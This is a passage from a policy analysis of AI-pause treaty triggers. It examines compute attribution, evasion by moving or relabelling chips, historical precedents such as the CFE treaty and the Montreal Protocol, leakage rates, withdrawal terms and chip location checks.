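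Much of this spread has little to do with attribution. The location estimate is the oldest, and its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They consider the distribution between countries broadly representative, but they count only large clusters and rely heavily on public announcements. The American share of new compute has also been rising. The Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that it was 78% in the first half of 2026.

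The ownership estimate leaves out roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips. Adding them would raise China's share from just over 5% to about 8.5%, close to the trade figure. The 18% figure, which 何 also reported, is higher than the 10% only because it counts every chip equally, regardless of power. If both percentages are right, the average AI chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that counted chips instead of computing power would therefore make China's share look much larger.

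None of these estimates measures how much compute Chinese developers use. Epoch AI's ownership and smuggling estimates both leave out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Grunewald judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had bought legally or made by the end of 2025 were slightly more than half, the total in use would be a little under 2.4 million, or about 11% of the world's compute. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different dates. If it is right, countries other than China would account for about 89%, slightly too little to meet a 90% trigger.

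Trade records also complicate attribution, because two countries can record the same goods differently. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese when it reaches China but never appears in Taiwan's exports to China. The customs category covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers. A treaty that relied on customs data would have to specify whose records to use.

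The clearest evidence that the rule for assigning clusters to countries can shift a large share of compute comes from data centres outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the study used as a proxy for compute. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share was 56% by value.

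They also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, counting by operator would raise the US share from 54% to about 76%. The true increase is probably smaller, because China discloses little about its data centres and the dataset is likely to miss many of them. Operators also don't always own the chips they run, so drafters who choose an owner rule would have to specify whether they mean the operator or the owner of the chips.

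### Soviet tanks in 1990

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Equipment east of the Urals didn't count. Twenty-two states from NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Paris on November 19, 1990. They had met in Vienna the day before to exchange figures on their forces, and within days several governments suspected the Soviet figures were far too low.

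American officials told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to units in Asia or depots beyond the Urals. Units that had given up all their treaty-limited equipment were no longer open to routine inspection, so the number of inspectable Soviet sites fell from about 1,500 to under 1,000. A Soviet ambassador had told other diplomats in October to expect 1,600.

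The Soviet explanation of the missing equipment mostly held up. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had listed the transfers in a letter to the US Secretary of State, James Baker, five weeks before the exchange. The figures showed that Soviet tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles west of the Urals had fallen from about 142,000 in July 1988 to 64,000. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items in January 1991, and the dispute faded.

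A much smaller relabelling caused more trouble. The Soviet command had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given other equipment to new coastal defence units. The treaty did not cover naval forces, so Soviet diplomats argued that these 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces no longer counted. They also excluded nearly 1,800 armoured vehicles belonging to the nuclear missile forces, describing the vehicles as internal security equipment.

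The argument had some basis, because the United States had insisted on leaving navies out. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger* reports that one State Department expert thought the Soviet general staff wanted to make that point. Pentagon officials called it "plain old chiseling". Every other signatory, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected the Soviet reading. On February 14, 1991, the Soviet Union submitted revised data that still left the equipment out, and Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

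The two sides settled in June 1991. The table separates what the Soviet Union was entitled to do from what the other states disputed.

| Soviet action | Legal position | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Moving equipment east of the Urals before signature | Lawful | A pledge to destroy or convert 14,500 items there |
| Reassigning army equipment to naval infantry and coastal defence | Rejected by every other signatory | The equipment stayed in its new units but counted against the Soviet limits, with equal cuts elsewhere |
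| Excluding the missile forces' armoured vehicles | Disputed | A separate cap, outside the main limits |
| Treating the naval units as closed to inspection | Disputed | No routine inspections, but other states could demand challenge inspections |

Counting the naval equipment was the strongest part of the settlement. The Soviet Union made a legally binding commitment to cut 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, the same numbers it had reassigned to the naval units. But it met part of this obligation by modifying 753 armoured vehicles into a similar-looking type that the treaty did not limit.

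The pledge on equipment beyond the Urals was weaker. The Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 items there in the last months of negotiation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and it promised to destroy or convert only 14,500, less than 30% of them. The pledge provided for no inspections, only "sufficient visible evidence" that satellites could photograph. Russia inherited the pledge and announced in November 1995 that it could not afford to finish that year. In 1996 the other states accepted a new deadline of 2000, and Russia agreed to let experts examine the equipment before it was scrapped.

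Bush could hold out for a settlement because he had not yet submitted the treaty for ratification. If B relabelled clusters, A would have the same leverage only until it ratified.

Counting by location also made more sense for tanks than it does for chips. A tank beyond the Urals was thousands of kilometres from Western Europe and would have taken time to bring back, so moving it there made a surprise attack harder. A developer can use a cluster from almost anywhere, so moving chips to another country may change the count without reducing what the developer can do with them.

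### Ships that change flag

Merchant shipping shows what can happen when a count relies on a label that is easier to change than a location. The Ballast Water Convention counted each ship for the state whose flag it flew, regardless of who owned it. Most of the ships in Panama's fleet belong to foreigners who registered them there for lower costs or lighter rules. An owner can change a ship's flag without changing the ship, its crew or its cargo.

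At the time of the IMO's recount, the convention was less than half a percentage point short of its trigger. Shipowners could have closed that gap by reflagging fewer than one ship in 200, assuming average size, from states outside the convention to states inside it. No government would have changed its policy, and a recount would have confirmed that the trigger had been met.

Changing the nominal owner is often no harder. In 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, Kuwait transferred eleven of its tankers to a new American company that it controlled, so that they could fly the American flag and get the US Navy's protection. A count by flag or by registered owner would have treated the tankers as American. The reviewer would have had to trace the company's parent to find Kuwait.

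Reflagging only partly frees shipowners from the convention, because its members also apply the rules to foreign ships in their ports. A cluster doesn't need to enter a port, so signatories would need another source of leverage, such as the supply of new chips and spare parts.

### Military, sovereign and inference-only clusters

Governments will probably ask to exempt some clusters from a pause, starting with military ones. If the treaty also left those clusters out of the count, B could trigger the pause by declaring 2.22 of its units military. It would otherwise have to hide the same number of units, but this way it wouldn't have to say anything false or conceal a building.

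A signatory could use the same exemption to keep chips out of the pause, and this would affect the covered share as little as leaving them undeclared would.

The 1991 settlement suggests that it is better to count every chip, whatever its label, and negotiate exemptions separately. A military cluster could stay closed to routine inspections, as the Soviet naval units did, provided other states could demand a challenge inspection. If drafters exempt military clusters from the pause itself, they should add those chips to N, because the pause would not restrain them. If A, B, C and 37 small states had joined and A exempted 5 of its units, the covered share would fall from 93.7% to 88.7%, and A would have to give up part of the exemption before the pause could begin.

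A different problem is that the label "sovereign" may not describe who controls a cluster. Governments often use it for data centres they want within their borders and free from foreign interference. But of the 775 projects that Richardson and colleagues studied, 537 involved a foreign government or company as operator, funder, supplier or owner. A treaty that exempted sovereign clusters would have to specify whether the word refers to the land, the chips or the operator.

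Governments could enlarge an exemption limited to government-owned clusters by buying private clusters or taking them over before the count. The exemption might look small at first, since Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance had fallen below 20% by 2025.

Some companies would want an exemption for inference, which means running a finished model for users rather than training a new one. Many AI chips can do both, so a cluster that only served customers on the counting date could start training the next day. States can't yet verify what a data centre computes, so they would have to rely mostly on the owner's word. An exemption would be safer if it required a physical change, such as removing the high-speed connections that let thousands of chips work on one training run. Inspectors could see that change, though an owner might reverse it later.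 Until inspectors had confirmed the change, the cluster should count like any other.

### A look-back date for transfers

Drafters can make last-minute transfers pointless by counting a cluster according to its status on an earlier date. In 1990 the negotiators had Soviet figures for July 1988, when 41,580 tanks stood west of the Urals, twice as many as the Soviet Union declared when it signed the treaty. If the treaty had also covered equipment that left the area after July 1988, the transfers wouldn't have exempted it.

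A look-back date can't apply to the whole inventory of chips because, at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of the compute in use on the counting date would not have existed twelve months earlier. The rule should therefore cover only changes of host, owner or label. New chips would count where their owner first installed them, and transferred chips would keep their previous classification for a year.

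Rapid growth makes this rule harder for B to evade. To lower its share by 2 points through an early transfer, B would have to transfer chips more than a year before the count. By the count, the world's stock would have more than tripled, so chips that made up 2% of it when transferred would make up only 0.6%. If B's other purchases kept pace with everyone else's, B would have to transfer 6.6 of its 12 units to lower its share by 2 points. B could still direct new purchases to data centres in signatory states, because chips it had never installed at home would have no earlier classification to keep.

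The negotiators should choose a date that has already passed when they announce it, because a future date would give every owner a deadline for moving clusters. Owners can react quickly to a new rule. Nanos and colleagues reported that within about two weeks of the American rule on remote access, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

The same rule overstates the signatories' share when chips go from signatories to holdouts. If A sold 5 units to D a month before the count, the official share would stay at 93.7% although the true share had fallen to 88.7%, and the pause would begin with 11.3 units outside it. Drafters could instead count recently transferred chips as outside the pause if either the old state or the new one had not joined. That would protect the other signatories from a pause that begins too early, but any signatory could then block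 the pause by transferring just over 3.7 units to a holdout.

At the January 2026 scale, 3.7 units are about 555,000 H100-equivalents, nearly seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. A signatory could hardly transfer that much without other governments noticing. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty also must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect, provided its entry into force isn't unduly delayed. The Soviet Union could move its tanks freely because it had not yet signed anything. A pause treaty could go further and forbid transfers to holdouts from the day each state ratifies, so that other signatories could cite any such transfer as a clear breach.

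### Counting a cluster for both owner and host

If a cluster is attributed only by location or only by owner, B can avoid having its chips counted as its own. Under a location rule, B can place the chips in a signatory's territory and still own them. Under an owner rule, it can sell them to a signatory's company and keep them on its own territory. Drafters can prevent both by making attribution depend on both the host country and the owner.

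One version counts the cluster twice, so if B owns a cluster in A, the chips add to A's total as host and to B's total as owner. A stricter version counts every cluster once and puts it inside the pause only if both the host state and the owner's state have joined. In the table, chips have moved but not changed owner. The middle column assumes that every state except B has joined, and the last column that A, B, C and 37 small states have joined.

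| Rule | Units B must place in signatory states to start the pause | Units signatories must place in holdout states to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 2 | 3.7 |
| Owner | No effect | No effect |
| Counted for both owner and host | More than B has | 4.11 |
| Inside only if both have joined | No effect | 3.7 |

With double counting, B could place all 12 units in signatory states and the share would still be only 89.3%, because they would also remain in N. If the chips changed owner without moving, the results for location and owner would swap and the other two would stay the same. Either rule that combines location and owner therefore stops B from starting the pause by selling the chips on paper or moving them. Double counting makes the pause slightly harder to block, but its totals add up to more than the world's compute, which would be hard to explain to a parliament.

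The strict rule can leave out chips that the pause would restrain. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If the US joined and China didn't, the American government could shut those data centres down, yet the strict rule would count them as outside. The rule is easier to defend for an American-owned cluster in a state that hasn't joined, because the US could order the company to stop but couldn't prevent the host state from seizing the chips.

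Tracing every owner would also be difficult. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total investment in their data, and finding the ultimate owner may be even harder. If the reviewer counted every cluster with an unidentified owner as outside, missing ownership records could prevent the pause.

Drafters could limit the work by applying the stricter test only to clusters that have moved or changed owner since the look-back date, and using location for the rest. The parties to a recent transfer would have to document the buyer, its parent company, its main lenders and any right to take the chips back. Until they did, the chips would count as outside. B could still move clusters into signatory states for cheaper electricity, but the move wouldn't help it trigger a pause it hadn't joined.

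## Clusters moved to non-signatories after the pause begins

A look-back date protects the count that starts the pause, but it doesn't stop a company from moving its clusters the day after the pause begins. Suppose A, B, C and 37 small states have joined, and the pause covers 93.7% of the world's compute. If companies from A then move 10 units to D, a non-signatory, the covered share falls to 83.7% and the holdouts' compute rises from 6.3 units to 16.3. D alone would have 14 units, more than B, and could let anyone train on them.

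A's government might have arranged the move, tolerated it or failed to notice it. B faces the same new competitor in each case.

### Four ways out

Companies can get around a pause by four routes, which differ greatly in speed and visibility.

| Route | Rough time needed | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips already in a holdout state | Days or weeks | Very little, unless a contract or company filing becomes public |
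| Moving the company or its researchers | Weeks or months | A new headquarters is public, but individual moves may not be |
| Shipping chips | Weeks if powered buildings are waiting, otherwise as long as it takes to build them | Export records, and missing chips at inspected sites |
| Building new capacity | About 4 to 12 months | Construction sites, which satellites can photograph |

Only the building times come from published figures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest frontier data centre took around four months to build, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, so companies leaving the United States might need longer. It adds that limited grid capacity, permitting rules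 and political opposition are becoming more serious obstacles in the United States, so some companies will have reasons to build abroad even without a pause.

Renting is fastest because only data has to cross the border. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in under fifteen minutes. But companies can rent only clusters that already exist. In the worked example, the holdouts have 6.3 units between them, and much of that is presumably already in use.

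Rentals can also involve so many countries that it is hard to tell who is using the chips. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal in which a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, used chips in Norway through the British company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Yet Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document listed the subsidiary only as a significant customer. The arrangement might have stayed private if Nscale had not wanted to sell shares.

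Moving clusters is slower than shipping the chips, because the chips need electricity and cooling where they arrive. At the January 2026 scale, 10 units are 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If each H100-equivalent needed 1.1 kilowatts, as in OpenAI's fleet, D would have to supply about 1.65 gigawatts. Unless D had spare data centres, the move would take at least as long as building a new gigawatt site. Smaller moves are more plausible. In October 2026 the cloud company Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, to start operating in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). At the same power per chip, that site could run about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 units at the January 2026 scale. But if the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be six times larger by July 2027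 than in January 2026, and the same site will amount to only half a unit.

When researchers move, the covered share doesn't change, because it counts only chips. But their work can make chips more useful. The computation needed to train a model of a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If researchers in D kept up that pace, D's 4 units could do after a year what B's entire stock of 12 units can do today. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so even a small group could matter.

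### One count or a continuing condition

A treaty's trigger condition normally has to be met only once. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership later falls below the number needed for it to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. A pause with a one-time trigger would therefore stay in force after the 10 units moved to D, or even if A's companies moved 40 units. B and C would then still be bound while most of the leader's chips were training models abroad.

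B and C would have few remedies. They could give notice of withdrawal and wait, or accuse A of a breach, but only if the treaty forbade the move. General treaty law also allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that this might apply if a holdout gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they could hardly claim that if their negotiators had discussed offshore clusters.

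A continuing condition would release B and C automatically, but it would also let A end the pause whenever it liked. With a 90% bar, A would need to move just over 3.7 units, about 5% of its stock, to a holdout. B could do the same with 31% of its chips and C with 46%. A government that regretted joining could end the pause without giving notice or breaking a rule, by failing to stop its companies from leaving.

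The condition could also fail without any clusters moving. If the signatories stopped adding chips while the holdouts' stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the holdouts would pass 10.41 units in about five months, and the covered share would drop below 90%.

Drafters could make the pause lapse at a lower share than the one that started it. The Genocide Convention, for example, needed twenty parties to take effect but would lapse only if withdrawals left fewer than sixteen. The table applies the idea to a pause that began at 93.7%.

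| Share below which the pause lapses | Units a signatory must move to end it | As a percentage of A's stock | Could B end it alone? | Holdouts' compute at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 5% | Yes | 10 units |
| 85% | 8.7 | 12% | Yes | 15 units |
| 80% | 13.7 | 20% | No | 20 units |
| Two thirds | 27.0 | 39% | No | 33.3 units |

A lower threshold makes sabotage harder, but it also requires the remaining signatories to tolerate more competition. At 80%, B could be bound while the holdouts had well over 1.5 times its compute. No figure in the table would satisfy both a government worried about A escaping the pause and one worried about being trapped in it.

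### Making the duty follow the owner

The dilemma eases if moved compute still counts for the state it left and that state remains responsible for it. The official share then stays at 93.7% when A's companies move 10 units to D. A can't end the pause by exporting chips, and it is in breach if anyone uses them for training that the pause forbids.

The rule has to cover each way a company could avoid it. Chips that were in A at activation are easy to assign to A. New chips that a company from A installs directly in D have never been in A, so the treaty would have to assign them to the parent company's home state. For rented chips, the duty has to fall on the customer, because otherwise A's developers could train on machines that a company in D owns. A company could also move its headquarters to D to escape these duties, so its home state should be the one it had at activation. Any successor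 that takes over most of its chips or staff should be assigned the same home state.

The American rule on remote access already covers Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad in this way. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies once a data centre gives them more compute than 12 million on a US government performance scale, or about 760 H100s. The 2,000 B200s in Norway would be roughly six times the limit. Operators must add up the compute in linked data centres that work as one, so they can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between those sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have been exported, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale.

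The United States can enforce that rule by refusing future shipments of American chips to operators who ignore it. A would have similar leverage over companies with assets, staff or customers in A. It would have much less over a company that had moved everything to D, and none over D's government if it seized the chips.

After a seizure, the official count would still show 93.7% even though 16.3 units were outside anyone's control, and B would have good reason to object. The treaty could therefore keep two figures. The covered share would still assign moved chips to A, so A couldn't end the pause by moving them. A separate estimate of unrestrained compute would determine when the other signatories may leave early. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their proportion, which supports an absolute limit here.

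If that limit were 15 units, moving 10 units to D would allow B and C to leave on short notice, but not A. A would then risk being bound while B was free, the outcome A joined to avoid. But B might exploit this clause by paying a company from A to move its clusters to D. A should therefore have perhaps ninety days to recover or disable the chips before anyone may leave, and if B leaves, A should be released too. A could then end the pause by moving clusters only if B chose to leave in response, whereas under an ordinary continuing condition A could end it without anyone's cooperation.

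### The Montreal Protocol

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol faced the same problem with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. If only some countries restricted these chemicals, manufacturers could move to the others and export from there.

The protocol had a two-part trigger. At least eleven parties had to ratify, and together they had to account for two thirds or more of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. American negotiators had wanted 90%, but others objected that a single large consumer could then block the treaty. Enough parties ratified in time for the protocol to take effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

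The Montreal Protocol's trigger was based on consumption in 1986, so nobody could affect it by moving a factory in 1988. An AI pause can't copy this fixed baseline directly, because the stock of chips grows too fast. The Montreal trigger was also a one-time test, so the protocol would have stayed in force even if consumption had later moved to non-parties. The negotiators relied on trade rules to prevent such a move.

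Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect. Exports needed a different rule because of how the protocol measured consumption:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that made 100 tons of a controlled chemical and exported 30 had an official consumption of 70 tons, so it could make room under its limit by exporting more. From 1993, exports to non-parties no longer reduced the total. If the 30 tons went to a non-party, the exporter's official consumption was 100 tons. An amendment agreed in 1990 went further and banned such exports. The 1993 accounting rule is a close precedent for counting compute moved to a non-signatory against the state it left.

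The protocol also provided for import bans on products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The parties considered extending the bans to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and concluded in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Signatories to a pause treaty would face the same difficulty. They could block an AI service run from D, but they couldn't easily tell whether a foreign company had used it to design a drug or write software.

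A non-party could avoid the trade restrictions by supplying data that convinced the parties it was following the rules. This mattered for Taiwan, which complied in practice but couldn't join because it isn't a UN member. A pause treaty would need a similar provision, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and might again be unable to join.

South Korea joined in 1992, and every UN member eventually did. The trade ban probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other causes. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and manufacturers were introducing substitutes that made it cheaper to give up CFCs. A black market still appeared in the 1990s, when smugglers brought CFCs into the United States.

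Trade restrictions might work less well for AI. A country that made refrigerators needed foreign buyers and a steady supply of coolant, so a ban hurt it quickly. D could train a model for its own use without selling anything abroad, and its existing chips would keep working for years. Frontier models also have no close substitute that would make them easy to give up.

### Withholding chips, help and markets

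MIRI's draft treaty relies on similar pressure. In a post about countries that refuse to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, argues that a coalition can be effective without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The proposed measures affect the four routes differently.

Export controls would stop signatories from shipping AI chips, or the machines that make them, to holdouts. Since new capacity needs new chips, the controls would also limit building abroad. This is realistic for now because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The team also expects holdouts' existing hardware to wear out or become obsolete, but that would take years,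 and the 10 units in D could do a great deal of training before then.

Because signatories would keep their chips in monitored sites, inspectors could notice missing hardware and check that non-signatories weren't renting the remaining chips remotely. Nobody would monitor D's data centres, though, so the treaty would have to restrain companies from signatory states that rented computing power there.

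The draft does this through "do-not-assist" duties, which would make it illegal for people and organisations anywhere to fund, host, supervise, teach, equip or publish banned research. A researcher who moved to D would risk arrest on returning home. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations, and whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make it more expensive for D to hire them.

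Such duties are easiest to enforce against people who want to keep a home, family or bank account in a signatory state, and would have less effect on someone who had left for good. They would also restrict ordinary scientific publishing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

The team proposes both rewards and pressure for the holdouts themselves. Poorer states that joined would get technical help as well as access to the coalition's clusters. States that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services, limits on raw materials for their AI industry and visa bans. Recruiting D would bring 4 units under the pause and remove its largest refuge.

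The team admits that monitoring holdouts is expensive, and most expensive at the start, when many states have not joined and few members share the cost. It expects the United States and China to do much of the early work. That arrangement would fail if either country were a holdout.

### Checking where a chip is

A signatory that has to answer for chips abroad needs to know where they are. One way is to have each chip answer a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

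maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A prompt reply to a server inside A can therefore show that the chip hasn't moved to a distant country, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it.

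The method is less useful near borders, where 500 kilometres can span several countries, and it doesn't reveal who is using the chip. An owner could also disconnect a chip or refuse to update its software, so the treaty would have to count any chip that stops responding as missing until an inspector has seen it.

The technology exists, but no international system uses it. In December 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it had built location software based on such delays that customers could choose to install. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that remote checks were still at an early stage and that owners could probably get around them if nobody knew where the chips were to begin with. In August 2026, the think tank IFP recommended that a US government body and industry form a consortium to prototype and deploy verification technology. If a pause began soon, inspectors would have to record each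 chip by hand, and location checks could only supplement their visits.

### Leaving the treaty

A state can also take its chips outside the pause by withdrawing. Under MIRI's draft, a withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help neutralise its large clusters and anything else that would let it build superintelligence. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the coalition could still act against it.

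This would stop A from training on its 70 units the day after it left. But A might refuse to ratify a treaty that made it give up its chips before leaving, especially if it feared that B would cheat. The provision also punishes a state equally whether it leaves because others have broken the rules or because it wants to race ahead.

Finke recommends four months' notice instead. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, only about 28% had a notice period that short or shorter. The recommendation is based on a scenario in which a holdout that had been far behind gets enough chips for a frontier training run and starts building a data centre. If construction takes four months, signatories that give notice when it starts can resume development when it ends. With twelve months' notice, the holdout could train for eight months before the signatories could resume.

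Finke assumes that signatories can't reliably prevent or predict a holdout's growth, while MIRI expects export controls and surveillance to do both. Drafters don't have to decide in advance who is right, because the treaty could require twelve months' notice of withdrawal in general and four months' notice once unrestrained compute had passed the agreed limit. Signatories leaving for that reason could keep their clusters, but any state that had moved chips to a holdout would still have to neutralise its clusters.

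### How much activity would move

There is no record of an AI pause from which to estimate relocation. The closest measured effect is carbon leakage, in which a country restricts emissions and some of the polluting activity moves elsewhere. Economists express it as

leakage rate = increase in emissions outside ÷ reduction inside

A rate of 20% means that for every 100 tons a country cuts, emissions elsewhere rise by 20.

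In 2014 the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion pooled 25 studies of carbon leakage, most of which used models of the world economy. Typical estimates ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. When the policy included a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%. However, Mustafa Babiker calculated in 2005 that leakage could reach 130% under certain assumptions about heavy industry, meaning the policy would increase global emissions.

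Studies of what happened after real policies began have generally found less movement. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in 2019 of leakage from European manufacturing under the EU's carbon market, but carbon prices were low for much of the period and many factories received their permits free. By contrast, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions in only some countries, increased the carbon contained in those countries' imports from the others by about 8%.

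To apply these rates to the worked example, suppose that a third of the signatories' compute, about 31 units, had been doing work that the pause forbids, and that the leakage rate is the share of those units that moves to holdouts. Most clusters would have no reason to leave if they could keep running existing models for customers.

| Leakage rate | Units that move | Covered share by location | Holdouts' compute |
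|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 92.1% | 7.9 units |
| 14% | 4.4 | 89.3% | 10.7 units |
| 25% | 7.8 | 85.9% | 14.1 units |

At the average rate, ordinary business decisions would end a pause that required 90% coverage to continue, even if no government wanted it to fail. This is a strong argument against requiring as much coverage to continue a pause as to trigger it.

The real rate could be well outside this range. It could be higher because a pause would forbid frontier training altogether, and a company that expected to gain the lead by continuing would accept very high moving costs. A carbon price only makes steel somewhat more expensive, and moving a steelworks may cost more than paying it. But the rate could also be lower, because a few governments control the supply of AI chips, whereas governments can't easily stop the world steel trade from adjusting. If those few enforced export controls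 well, companies would relocate mainly by renting compute and moving researchers, and the holdouts' total would rise slowly.

### Hosts that won't or can't enforce the pause

Duties that follow the owner may fail if a powerful state protects the clusters. MIRI's draft allows the coalition to escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. That might deter D, but trying to seize chips in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The MIRI Technical Governance Team compares the pressure on holdouts with the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, so this kind of pressure can fail against a determined government.

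Export controls are also weaker if the host makes its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In a scenario with strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the American lead in 2027 rises from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 it is 17 times if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if production grows quickly. These results suggest that controls could halve the compute available to Chinese companies, at least for a while, but that a large non-signatory could eventually replace much of what it lost.

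Signatories may also fail to control clusters on their own territory. The US spent months investigating Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese developers. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the US Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the agency responsible, and that officials delayed blacklisting the company despite pressure from others in the government. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities only on November 23, after the affair became a public scandal. Enforcement would be even harder for a small signatory with fewer investigators and perhaps one foreign data centre that provides much of its investment.

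The treaty could therefore require coalition inspectors at every large cluster in a signatory state and allow challenge inspections at 24 hours' notice, as MIRI proposes. Foreign owners should also have to agree, before installing any chips, that the coalition may disable the chips if inspectors lose access. If one of the 37 small signatories hosted 3 units for foreign companies and then expelled the inspectors, uncontrolled compute would rise from 6.3 units to 9.3 that day, although no chip had moved and no state had left the treaty.

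## Comparing trigger designs against every tactic

A safeguard against one tactic can make another easier, so drafters need to test the whole trigger rather than one clause at a time. The table below applies five designs to the worked example. Every head-count threshold is 40 states and every compute threshold is 90%. The strengthened two-part trigger adds cautious counting (with errors of 5% for signatories and 20% for holdouts), a look-back date for clusters that have moved, and duties that follow a cluster's owner abroad. The named-state trigger lists A, B and C, which together hold 90 units.

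In the rows on false figures and early moves, B is the only holdout when someone tries to start the pause too soon, and A, B, C and 37 small states have joined when someone tries to block it.

| Tactic | Head count alone | Compute share, declared figures | Two-part, declared figures | Two-part, strengthened | Named states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token signatures | Fails: 40 small states start a pause covering 4% | Holds: all 60 small states have only 6 units | Holds: the share can't pass 88% without B | Holds, for the same reason | Holds: only A, B and C count |
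| Paid abstention | Fails: 25 absences block it | Mostly holds: D can't block it with all 60 small states, but C can with 21 | Fails: D blocks it with 24 small states | Fails: C blocks it with one small state | Holds, unless a listed state takes the money |
| Understating compute | No effect on the start | Weak: B hides 2.22 units to start it | Weak: 2.22 units | Better: 4.26 units | No effect on the start |
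| Overstating a rival | No effect | Weak: 4.11 extra units block it | Weak: 4.11 units | Worse: 1.94 units | No effect |
| Moves before the count | No effect on the start | Weak: 2 units start it, 3.7 block it | Weak: 2 and 3.7 units | Mixed: B can't start it this way, but 1.8 units sent to a holdout block it | No effect on the start |
| Moves after activation | Fails: no duty follows the chips | Fails, for the same reason | Fails, for the same reason | Mostly holds, unless the host seizes the chips | Fails: listed states' companies can move to D |

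None of the five catches chips that a signatory leaves undeclared. Only later inspections can find them.

Paying small states to abstain gains D nothing under a compute share alone, because D and all sixty of them hold exactly 10 units and the other three states still reach 90%. Adding the forty-state requirement lets D block the pause with 24 recruits. Adding cautious counting then lets C block it with only one small state, because it limits the holdouts to about 8.09 units and C has 8. C probably wouldn't have to pay that state, since at least one of sixty parliaments is likely to be late.

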